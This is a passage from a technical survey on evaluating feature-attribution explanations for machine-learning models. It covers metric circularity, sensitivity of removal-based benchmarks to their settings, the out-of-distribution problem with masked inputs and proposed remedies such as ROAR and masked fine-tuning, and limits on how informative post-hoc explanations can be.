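One good reply to this charge is that a method designed for a test can still score badly on it, because an explainer has only a limited number of masks to learn from. Suppose an input has 100 features and the best linear surrogate would reach an R² of 0.6 on uniform masks. An ordinary regression fitted to 200 masks would reach about 0.8 on those masks but only about 0.2 on new ones. With 2,000 masks, it would reach about 0.58 on new ones. These figures treat the interactions that a linear surrogate can't fit as random noise. The same problem affected SPEX, which often scored below a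 linear fit when it had few masks.

Fresh masks are essential here because the worst fit would have scored best on the masks used for fitting. Han and colleagues recommend the usual split into training, validation and test sets. In their reconstructions, they used 1,000 altered inputs per explanation and kept a fifth of them for testing.

The other reply is that the user may want to predict the effect of removals, in which case a surrogate that does this well is useful even if its training resembled the test. But this defends a test only if its masks resemble the removals the user has in mind. Hardly anyone wants to delete a random half of a document. Someone who doubts a source wants to remove that source, and someone who wants a shorter prompt wants to remove the least useful sentences. Uniform masks help with fitting a surrogate, because each feature is missing half the time and its effect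 is easy to estimate, but that is no reason to use them for testing.

Circularity is also harmless when the competing methods share a target. If two methods both estimate leave-one-out scores, exact leave-one-out scores are the right standard, and the comparison shows which method gets closer with the same number of model runs. Circularity becomes a problem when a researcher uses a test built around one target to call methods with other targets unfaithful.

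### Optimising the metric directly

Zhou and Shah (2022) take the circularity to its conclusion in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They ask why, if a metric measures the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't search for the explanation with the best score.

Their target combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They delete words from most to least important, average the drop in output over all the steps, and subtract the average drop when they add the words back in the same order. The result depends only on how the words are ranked, but an average sentence in their data has 19 words and so about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try.

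They use *beam search* instead. It starts by trying each word as the most important one and keeps the 100 best candidates. It extends each of these with every possible second word, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked all the words. Zhou and Shah compared this with standard methods on a sentiment classifier for film reviews:

| Method | Target score (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the predicted class changes (lower is better) | Rank correlation with the effects of single deletions (higher is better) |
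|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search scored best on the measure it optimizes and took slightly less time than LIME. It still scored 0.697 when it kept only one candidate at each step, and took less than a tenth of LIME's time. Leave-one-out likewise has a perfect correlation in the last column because its scores are the single-deletion effects that the column tests.

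Zhou and Shah checked in several ways whether a search like this exploits quirks of the metric, and found little sign of it. For example, when they added random noise to the rankings, the beam-search rankings kept their lead on the target score. The results in the table are more mixed. Beam search also leads in the middle column, but that test deletes words in the same order as the target does. In the last column, which uses different masks, it falls behind LIME.

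In their most informative test, they gave reviews random labels, planted words or sentences that depended on the label, and trained new models, which had to rely on the planted text to predict the labels. They then counted how many of the planted words each explanation ranked at the top. Beam search came first or tied for first in three of the six versions of this test. When they planted sentences in only one class, it found 92% of the words, compared with 84% for LIME. When they planted sentences in both classes, it found 67%, compared with 72% for LIME and for leave-one-out. Beam search therefore didn't consistently lead at finding what the model used, despite its clear lead on the target metric.

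Tests with planted text avoid the circularity because the evaluator knows something the explainer can't look up by running the model on more masks. But they only cover rules a researcher can plant, in models trained for the purpose.

Zhou and Shah also point out the converse, that for any explanation method one can construct a metric that ranks it first, such as the distance from that method's own output. They present this distance as an obviously circular example, but infidelity has the same form, with φ* as the reference.

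### Forty versions of one test

In image research, deletion and insertion tests are called *pixel flipping*. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much the results depend on the set-up. It combined five removal rules, four patch sizes and two image classifiers into 40 versions of the test, and ran each on 100 ImageNet pictures.

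They ranked six gradient-based or related methods and a random baseline. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings across the 40 versions. Removing the least important patches first produced 23. In this second test, a good explanation should keep the output high for as long as possible. Three of the methods show how much the results can vary. Saliency uses the size of the plain gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network.

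| What fills the removed patches | Removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of random training images | Most important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |
| Parts of random training images | Least important | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Patches from an image generator | Most important | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Patches from an image generator | Least important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

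Integrated Gradients is either first or last, depending on choices that have nothing to do with how it works.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to how the classifier responds when patches are removed in random order. Suppose the probability of the original class, averaged over the whole random removal, is 0.2. Removing the most important patches first can lower that average by at most 0.2, because a probability can't go below zero, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. When the average can fall so little, good and bad explanations get similar scores in the first test, and small chance differences decide their ranking. Consistent with this, the gap between methods grew with the random-removal average when the most important patches went first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it when the least important went first (−0.92).

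Their solution is to subtract one area from the other, which gives the *symmetric relevance gain*:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \text{area with least important first} - \text{area with most important first}$$

If a removal rule makes the classifier lose confidence quickly, both areas shrink, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that shared effect. With this measure, the 40 versions gave only seven different rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring methods near the bottom.

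This is an improvement for anyone who wants a stable benchmark, but a stable ranking may not measure what a user cares about. The two removal orders test comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and SRG combines them, so a user who cares about only one loses information. The circularity also remains, because SRG is, apart from a scaling constant, the same quantity that Zhou and Shah used as their target, and beam search can optimise it directly.

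Blücher and colleagues also tested whether a method scores better when it uses the same removal rule as the test. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when computed with the same rule and 0.40 with the least suitable of the other rules they tried. The matching rule gave the best result, or came within 0.002 of it, in all eight comparisons they report.

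Even the mismatched Shapley values beat LRP (0.35) and leave-one-out (0.33). Blücher and colleagues take this as reassurance that the removal rule doesn't dominate the outcome. That is fair, but the Shapley values still had an advantage over methods like LRP because they scored the same 25 patches that the test removed. LRP scored single pixels, and the researchers averaged those scores within each patch. The result doesn't show how Shapley values would do in a test with different features.

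### When researchers choose the settings

If the settings can change the winner, a researcher can look for settings that favour a preferred method. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that this is possible using only settings that are common in published work, such as how many pixels to remove at a time and what to replace them with. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP on four image datasets.

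On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some choice of settings. On ImageNet, Saliency came first no matter how the search was directed, but in the same paper it had the worst average rank on ImageNet over all the settings, so some settings must have put it behind other methods. The search result therefore doesn't establish that larger images are harder to manipulate. The search could miss settings that would have changed the order because it maximised differences between raw scores, which also depend on the overall scale of the scores in each setting.

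A researcher who tries a few reasonable settings and reports the one with the clearest result can unintentionally produce the same bias as deliberate manipulation.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting in an agreed list and averaging the ranks. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP and KernelSHAP scored almost the same (0.29 and 0.31, lower is better), and Saliency did worse (0.41). The ranks varied so much between settings that these averages are a weak basis for choosing a method. The procedure also takes many more model runs, and someone still has to choose the list. Averaging treats all the listed settings as equally relevant, although a particular user may care about only one.

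### What a fair comparison reports

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use additive attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind a result. The paper sensibly treats a method's dependence on the baseline as a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones. The same standard suits test masks, since a score that depends on the mask distribution is informative if the reader knows the distribution.

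A comparison of methods should state the features, the removal rule, the mask distribution and the scale of the output, both for the explanations and for the test. It should also give the number of model runs each method used, because a method with ten times as many masks may win for that reason alone. Fixing these settings before seeing any results prevents researchers from choosing favourable ones.

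The 2026 taxonomy also recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. It cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that a method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. The advice is good, but metrics that share a removal rule also share its problems, so varying the masks and the removal rule may reveal more than adding another metric.

For surrogates, an evaluator can cover many mask distributions at once by reporting the mean squared error for each number of missing features. Independent masks with a single keep probability, LIME's masks and the Shapley kernel all give equal weight to masks of the same size, so a reader can combine these errors into the average for any of them. For our sentence, the narrow surrogate's squared error is 0 with no words or one word missing and 25 with both missing, while the broad surrogate's is 1.56 in all three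 cases.

Scores under several keep probabilities show the same thing in a more familiar form:

| Keep probability | R², narrow surrogate | R², broad surrogate | Highest R² for any linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −9.14 | −0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −1.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

A study that reported only the row for 0.5 would declare the broad surrogate the winner, and one that reported only the row for 0.9 would declare the narrow one. With all four rows, a reader can see that the order changes somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. (The two surrogates tie at exactly 0.75.)

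The last column gives the ceiling, the highest score a linear surrogate can reach at each keep probability, which puts the other columns in context. The broad surrogate reaches the ceiling at a keep probability of 0.5. In the next row it scores higher, at 0.46, but does worse relative to the ceiling, which is 0.62. At a keep probability of 0.3, even the best linear surrogate explains almost nothing.

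Metrics based on rankings also need a lower reference point. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the score for removing random pixels as that reference and measures how far each method scores above it. R² already has one, because always predicting the mean gives a score of zero.

Finally, the scores need error bars. Han and colleagues used 100 test points and Blücher and colleagues used 100 images, so a small gap between two methods may disappear on another 100 inputs, even if every other setting stays the same.

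## Do scores on masked inputs tell us about real inputs?

A comparison of explanation methods can report all its settings and still test the model on inputs it will never receive in use. An image classifier learns from photographs, and few photographs have grey squares over half their area. A sentiment model learns from whole sentences, not from fragments such as "Her acting to". If the output changes on inputs like these, the cause may be the missing information or the grey squares and gaps themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-distribution problem*, because the altered inputs don't come from the training distribution.

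A surrogate can have a perfect R² on masked inputs and still describe behaviour that the model never shows in real use.

The problem is worse for some features than for others. Deleting one retrieved document leaves a shorter but ordinary prompt, since a search assistant often has to answer from fewer documents. A loan application may arrive with the income field blank. In these cases, the model receives inputs like the masked ones in normal use. But deleting a random half of the words in a film review produces text that almost nobody writes.

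### What unfamiliar inputs do to an explanation

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find the usual argument for why this matters too weak. That argument, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. They reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the prediction. Training on masked inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

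Hase and colleagues argue that someone who hears that a word was "important" expects the score to reflect what the model learned from data. But training gives a model little guidance on inputs unlike its training data, so its outputs there can depend heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and settings such as regularisation. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such outputs *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey something other than what people expect.

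Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared when the model learned the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs agree on every real word and both give "superb" a score of 0.95. If one run gives the mask token 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the leave-one-out score of "superb" is 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second. The explanations would differ greatly even though the two models would behave identically for every user.

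### Testing five removal rules

To measure how much masking disturbs a model, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, identifying how one sentence relates to another (SNLI) and the sentiment of a film review (SST-2). They trained ten models with different random seeds for each combination of language model and task, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Removing tokens destroys information whichever removal rule is used, so they compared the falls in accuracy between rules.

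The two best rules were replacing each removed token with the mask token and changing the network's attention so that it ignored the removed tokens. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token for BERT on SST-2. The removal rule therefore has a substantial effect of its own.

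However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural an input is. The two best rules keep each remaining word in its original position, while deleting tokens closes the gaps. Some of the two rules' advantage may come from this extra information about position. The experiment also doesn't directly test the argument's central claim, that explanations vary with the random seed.

Hase and colleagues then trained models on masked inputs too, a method they call *Counterfactual Training*. Each text in a training batch gets a masked copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal rules. The paper's supplement reports that accuracy on unmasked inputs fell by an average of only about 0.7 points across six datasets, with the largest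 drop, 1.5 points, on a dataset of medical evidence.

The new training also changed the scores of explanation methods. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI, which is the drop in confidence, in percentage points, when only the selected words remain (lower is better). "Random search" tries many random sets of words and keeps the best one.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on masked copies |
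|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary models but loses to it on the others, and the gaps are larger than the reported uncertainty. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, also changed. For random search on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

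Hase and colleagues attribute these changes to masked inputs being unfamiliar to the model. They argue that a model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 on inputs unlike its training data, so a search can find sets of words with misleadingly good scores. This is a serious concern for methods that optimise a faithfulness metric directly, such as Zhou and Shah's beam search. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason for such scores. On the medical dataset, the best search found sets of words that made the model about 20 points *more* confident than the full text did, and the figure was almost the same after Counterfactual Training.

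Another explanation for the changes in the table is that the training changed how the models handle gaps. For example, if training masks "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" but keeps the positive label, the model learns that a gap before "fails" may hide a "never". Masking that word should then change the model's output less, so the word's score falls. The lower score describes the new model correctly, but it doesn't show that the old model's score was an artefact.

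### Filling the gaps with plausible values

One remedy is to make the masked inputs more natural without changing the model, by replacing the removed features with values drawn to fit the remaining ones. For text, a language model can generate words for each gap.

This can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose a loan model uses only income, returning 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. The application also lists tax paid, which is high exactly when income is high. Half of all applicants have a high income, and we explain the prediction for one of them.

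| What the model receives | Gaps filled to fit the rest | Gaps filled from all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of tax** | 0.25 | 0 |

If we fill in masked features with values that fit the rest of the input, we can infer income from tax, so the two features share the credit equally. The scores then measure what we can learn about the prediction from each feature, rather than what the model uses. If we draw the values from all applicants instead, tax correctly gets no credit, but we run the model on people with high tax and low income, who don't exist. No removal rule can avoid both problems, because separating the effects of two features that always move together requires inputs in which they vary separately.

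The same can happen with words. A person asked to fill the gap in "Her acting ___ fails to impress" might well choose "never". A language model might too, and it would then often restore the word that was supposed to be removed.

Hase and colleagues included this approach in their test, using BERT or RoBERTa to fill the gaps. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best rule, and the supplement reports that it was over ten times slower than the other rules. The accuracy comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used only one random mask per text here to save time, while for the other rules they drew ten and took a majority vote over the predictions. When each mask removes 80% of the tokens, about 89% of a text's tokens remain visible under at least one of ten masks, so the vote draws on much more of the text than a single prediction does. The result therefore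 doesn't establish that plausible fill-ins disturb a model more than mask tokens do.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which changes the model instead. In each training example, the evaluator masks the features that an explanation method ranks highest, then trains a new model on the masked data and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen masked inputs, so a large drop in accuracy should mean that the masked features carried information the task needs.

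*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of ROAR. It requires training a new model for each explanation method, which takes a lot of compute, and the masks can reveal the correct label. For example, if a method always masks the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one, the new model can classify every review by the position of the mask. Its accuracy then stays high, so the method looks unfaithful regardless of which words the original model used.

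Redundant words also cause difficulty. If two words carry the same information and the method masks only one, the new model can learn to use the other, even if the original model never did. Accuracy then stays high even though the explanation was right. Madsen and colleagues later addressed this by recalculating the explanation after each round of masking, so that the second word can rise in the ranking before the next round.

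Even without these difficulties, ROAR tests a new model rather than the one being explained. It measures how much worse the new model performs when trained without certain features, but a bank that has to explain a rejection needs to know how the original model made that decision. ROAR also evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't check a single explanation.

### Fine-tuning the model to accept masks

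A model that learns to handle all masks at once does not need to be retrained for every method. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train a model this way during fine-tuning, when a general language model learns a specific task. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.

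Models such as RoBERTa are pretrained on inputs with mask tokens, but usually only 12% or 15% of the tokens are masked, whereas a deletion test masks up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning may also make these models lose the ability to handle mask tokens. The new procedure draws the masking rate uniformly, so each possible number of missing tokens occurs in about the same share of the masked training examples. Counterfactual Training covers fewer cases. Its masked copies keep at most half of the tokens, while comprehensiveness tests inputs that keep between 50% and 95%.

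Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked inputs are still unusual for the model. They record the distribution of the network's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then test statistically whether the values on texts masked according to an explanation fall outside it. They acknowledge that this test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and nine ways of scoring tokens. With the procedure, methods that use masking became consistently more faithful, and they were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This is encouraging for masking, but the test also masks tokens, which favours methods that do the same.

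The approach measures the actual model rather than a stand-in if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model. If a differently trained model is already in use, fine-tuning produces a second model, and explanations of that model may not apply to the first. The method also requires access to the model's weights and training data, which outsiders rarely have.

### Limiting how much the test removes

Zheng and colleagues combine fine-tuning with smaller removals. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of features missing, up to a limit β. The test then never removes more than that share. It also picks the features to remove at random from those the explanation ranks highest, instead of removing all of them. In an input with d features, if the explanation selects the top s and the evaluator wants to remove a fraction α of these, the fraction actually removed is

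$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

For a text of 100 words with β = 0.1, a test removes at most ten words. If the explanation selects 40 words and α is 0.5, the test removes ten of them, rather than the 20 it would remove without this limit.

The same fine-tuned copy works for every explanation method, and its training masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the answer as ROAR's can. But limiting how much is removed, like using a high keep probability, can hide redundancy. If 20 sentences each contain the answer to a question, removing any ten of them doesn't change the model's output.

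Zheng and colleagues tested their metric by making versions of an explanation method with increasing amounts of random error. A good metric should rank versions with fewer added errors higher. Theirs did this better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. An ordinary removal test sometimes gave random explanations better scores than explanations that matched the known answer, which is strong evidence that the out-of-distribution problem can distort evaluations. The check assumes that the starting method was good, since adding errors to a bad ranking doesn't necessarily make it worse.

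The remedies differ in which model the resulting scores describe:

| Remedy | Model that the scores describe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible fill-ins | The original | Can credit features the model ignores |
| ROAR | A new model for each explanation method | Expensive training; masks can leak the answer |
| Masked fine-tuning or Counterfactual Training | The fine-tuned model | Applies to users only if the developer deploys that model |
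| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Tests only limited removals |

Filling in the masked parts with plausible content is the only remedy that leaves the model unchanged. The others adapt the model to masked inputs, which changes the responses that a mask-based explanation describes.

### Does a mask token avoid the problem?

Two papers from 2026 make conflicting claims about masking in large language models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how small formatting changes in a prompt affect 50 open models. They replaced words with a mask token chosen for each model, and say this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

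They support this with reasoning but don't test the token, and their other checks don't settle the question either. They prove that a sum of interactions reproduces the model's output on every masked version of a question, but any function of a mask has this property, including one with arbitrary values wherever a mask token appears. They also find that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions nearly reproduce all the outputs. This is evidence of structure in the masked function, since arbitrary values could rarely be summarised by so few interactions, but it doesn't show that the same structure governs the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

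In Qin and colleagues' main result, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when a formatting change left the model's answer the same. In the basic form of the method, an interaction among eight words adds and subtracts 256 outputs, at least 255 of them from questions with words masked. If reformatting shifts each output slightly and independently, the typical shift in the interaction is 16 times the typical shift in a single output. Interactions among many words would then be the least stable, which is what Qin and colleagues found. Their result may therefore be weaker evidence of how the models handle complete questions than it appears.

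*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position, that an explanation that depends on altering inputs is valid only if the model was trained on such altered inputs. Most current language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and they normally train on intact text. According to the paper, such models have no trained way to represent a missing word, and they never learned to treat vectors of zeros or padding tokens as an absence of information. That passage doesn't mention mask tokens, but its argument applies to any token that was missing from the training data.

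The paper, from the company Guide Labs, presents the company's own model, Steerling-8B, as the alternative. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which is trained to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask token. Its training texts therefore had anywhere from a few to nearly all of their tokens masked.

The claim about training is well founded, but it doesn't establish how badly autoregressive models handle masks. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one by Hase and colleagues, with the same words removed under several rules. Autoregressive models were trained on a great deal of text with blanks, ellipses and redactions, so they may handle some written placeholders well without special training.

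Training with a mask token also doesn't make the token mean "nothing was here". Steerling-8B learns to guess the hidden word, so in "Her acting ___ fails to impress" it may infer "never" from the context, much as a fill-in method would. The paper also doesn't fully apply its own standard. Its input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from the mask token's vector to the real word's vector. The paper describes the points on this line as states the model trained on, but the training procedure it describes uses whole tokens, not blends of two.

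Mask tokens give good results in BERT and RoBERTa, but those models were trained with them, so the results don't show that mask tokens are harmless for autoregressive models. These papers don't test that claim, and there is good reason to doubt it.

### What a perfect score allows

Even if the masked inputs are natural and an explanation is perfectly faithful on them, it may tell us little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with an extreme case, an "explanation" that repeats the prediction. If a bank explains a score of 0.3 by reporting that the score was 0.3, the explanation is perfectly faithful but unhelpful.

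Their alternative is to ask what an explanation rules out. Let 𝓕 be the set of all functions that the model might be, given what we already know about it. We see the prediction f(x₀), which leaves the functions that agree with it. We then see the explanation E(f, x₀), which leaves a smaller set:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

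An explanation might rule out a few odd functions and leave almost everything possible, so Günther and colleagues require more than a smaller set. They call an explanation *informative* if it reduces the set's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

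Here x₁, …, xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. If we can find a function in the set to match any labels we draw, the complexity is high, and we know little about what the model does on other inputs.

Under this definition, a model's gradient is informative if we know that the model is linear, because the prediction and gradient at one point determine the whole model. But if the model can deviate from a straight line by tiny, possibly steep ripples, the gradient at one point may reflect only a ripple, and we can change it without affecting the model anywhere else that matters. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then uninformative, however small the ripples are.

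### Why Shapley values can be uninformative

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. This result applies to the usual version of SHAP for tabular data, which replaces missing features with values drawn from the whole dataset.

An informal argument shows why this is so when features vary continuously. SHAP computes the scores from the model's average output over the whole dataset and its outputs on hybrids, which combine some of the applicant's values with values from other people. Each hybrid shares at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of 41,327.56, and a random new applicant has essentially no chance of sharing such a value.

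We can choose any ten new applicants and any output for each. A tree with enough branches can put a tiny box around each new applicant and return the chosen output inside it. The boxes can avoid all the hybrids, so the outputs for the hybrids stay the same. The average over the dataset changes very slightly, and a small adjustment elsewhere can normally restore it. The new tree then gives the original applicant the same prediction and SHAP scores, whatever outputs we chose for the other ten.

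SHAP scores that reveal almost nothing about an unrestricted tree can determine the whole model if we know the tree is small. Suppose we know the model is a tree with a single split, which returns 1 if one feature is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and all features are uniform between 0 and 1. If the prediction is 1 and SHAP gives income a score of 0.3 and everything else 0, the split must be on income. The score is the prediction minus the average output, so the average is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.3.

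Günther and colleagues prove more generally that SHAP is informative for trees of small depth. Gradients are informative if the model's slope and curvature are low, and counterfactual explanations are informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful by disclosing, and ideally proving, that the model has such a property.

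The other way to restore information is to extend the explanation with a guarantee from the developer that it holds throughout a region around the input. This rules out models that behave differently elsewhere in that region. The region has to include inputs that can really occur. If the removal rule uses fixed values, the 2ⁿ masked versions of a loan application are isolated points. By the argument about boxes, even a surrogate that matches the model on all of them, and so has an R² of 1 over the masks, would be uninformative about an unrestricted model.

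Günther and colleagues consider current local explanations meaningless for auditing and regulation unless they come with a statement about the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. They also doubt that explanations without such a statement satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

"Meaningless" is too strong, because their definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the model across the whole range of inputs, and many users want to know about one case. If removing a document changes a search assistant's answer, the user learns that the answer depended on that document, even if they learn almost nothing about other questions. The result also depends on how much we assume about the model. Trained models are not arbitrary functions, and a model that tests well on new data can't behave arbitrarily on most such data. But the warning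 is right for anyone who wants to infer from one applicant's explanation how a model treats others, because that inference relies on assumptions about the model that the explanation doesn't supply.

### High fidelity and lost accuracy

Fidelity can also mislead people who want to replace a complex model with a simple one. Here the surrogate is fitted to the model's predictions over a whole dataset, without masks. A developer might train a network to predict house prices, find that a linear surrogate has an R² of 0.96 against the network's predictions, and conclude that the surrogate is nearly as good as the network.

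To see what can go wrong, let y be the true outcome, f the network and g the surrogate. If the network has learned the average outcome for each input, then for any surrogate

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y - f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - g)^2]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the surrogate g, so the linear surrogate closest to the network is also the linear function closest to the outcomes. An ordinary regression on the outcomes would have found the same function without the network.

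Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 100, the network's mean squared error is 10, and ordinary linear regression has an error of 14. The network's predictions then have a variance of 90, and the surrogate differs from them by 4 on average, in squared error. Its R² against the network is 1 − 4/90, or 0.96. But its error on the outcomes is 14, so it has lost the network's entire advantage over linear regression. R² is high because most of the variation in the network's predictions was easy to capture, and a simpler model would have captured it too. (Real networks only approximate the average outcome, so the loss may not be exactly total.)

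This check is possible because ordinary data come with outcomes, so the developer can compare the surrogate's predictions with actual sale prices as well as with the network's predictions. A surrogate fitted over masked inputs can usually be checked only against the network, because there is no correct sale price for a house with its floor area set to zero.
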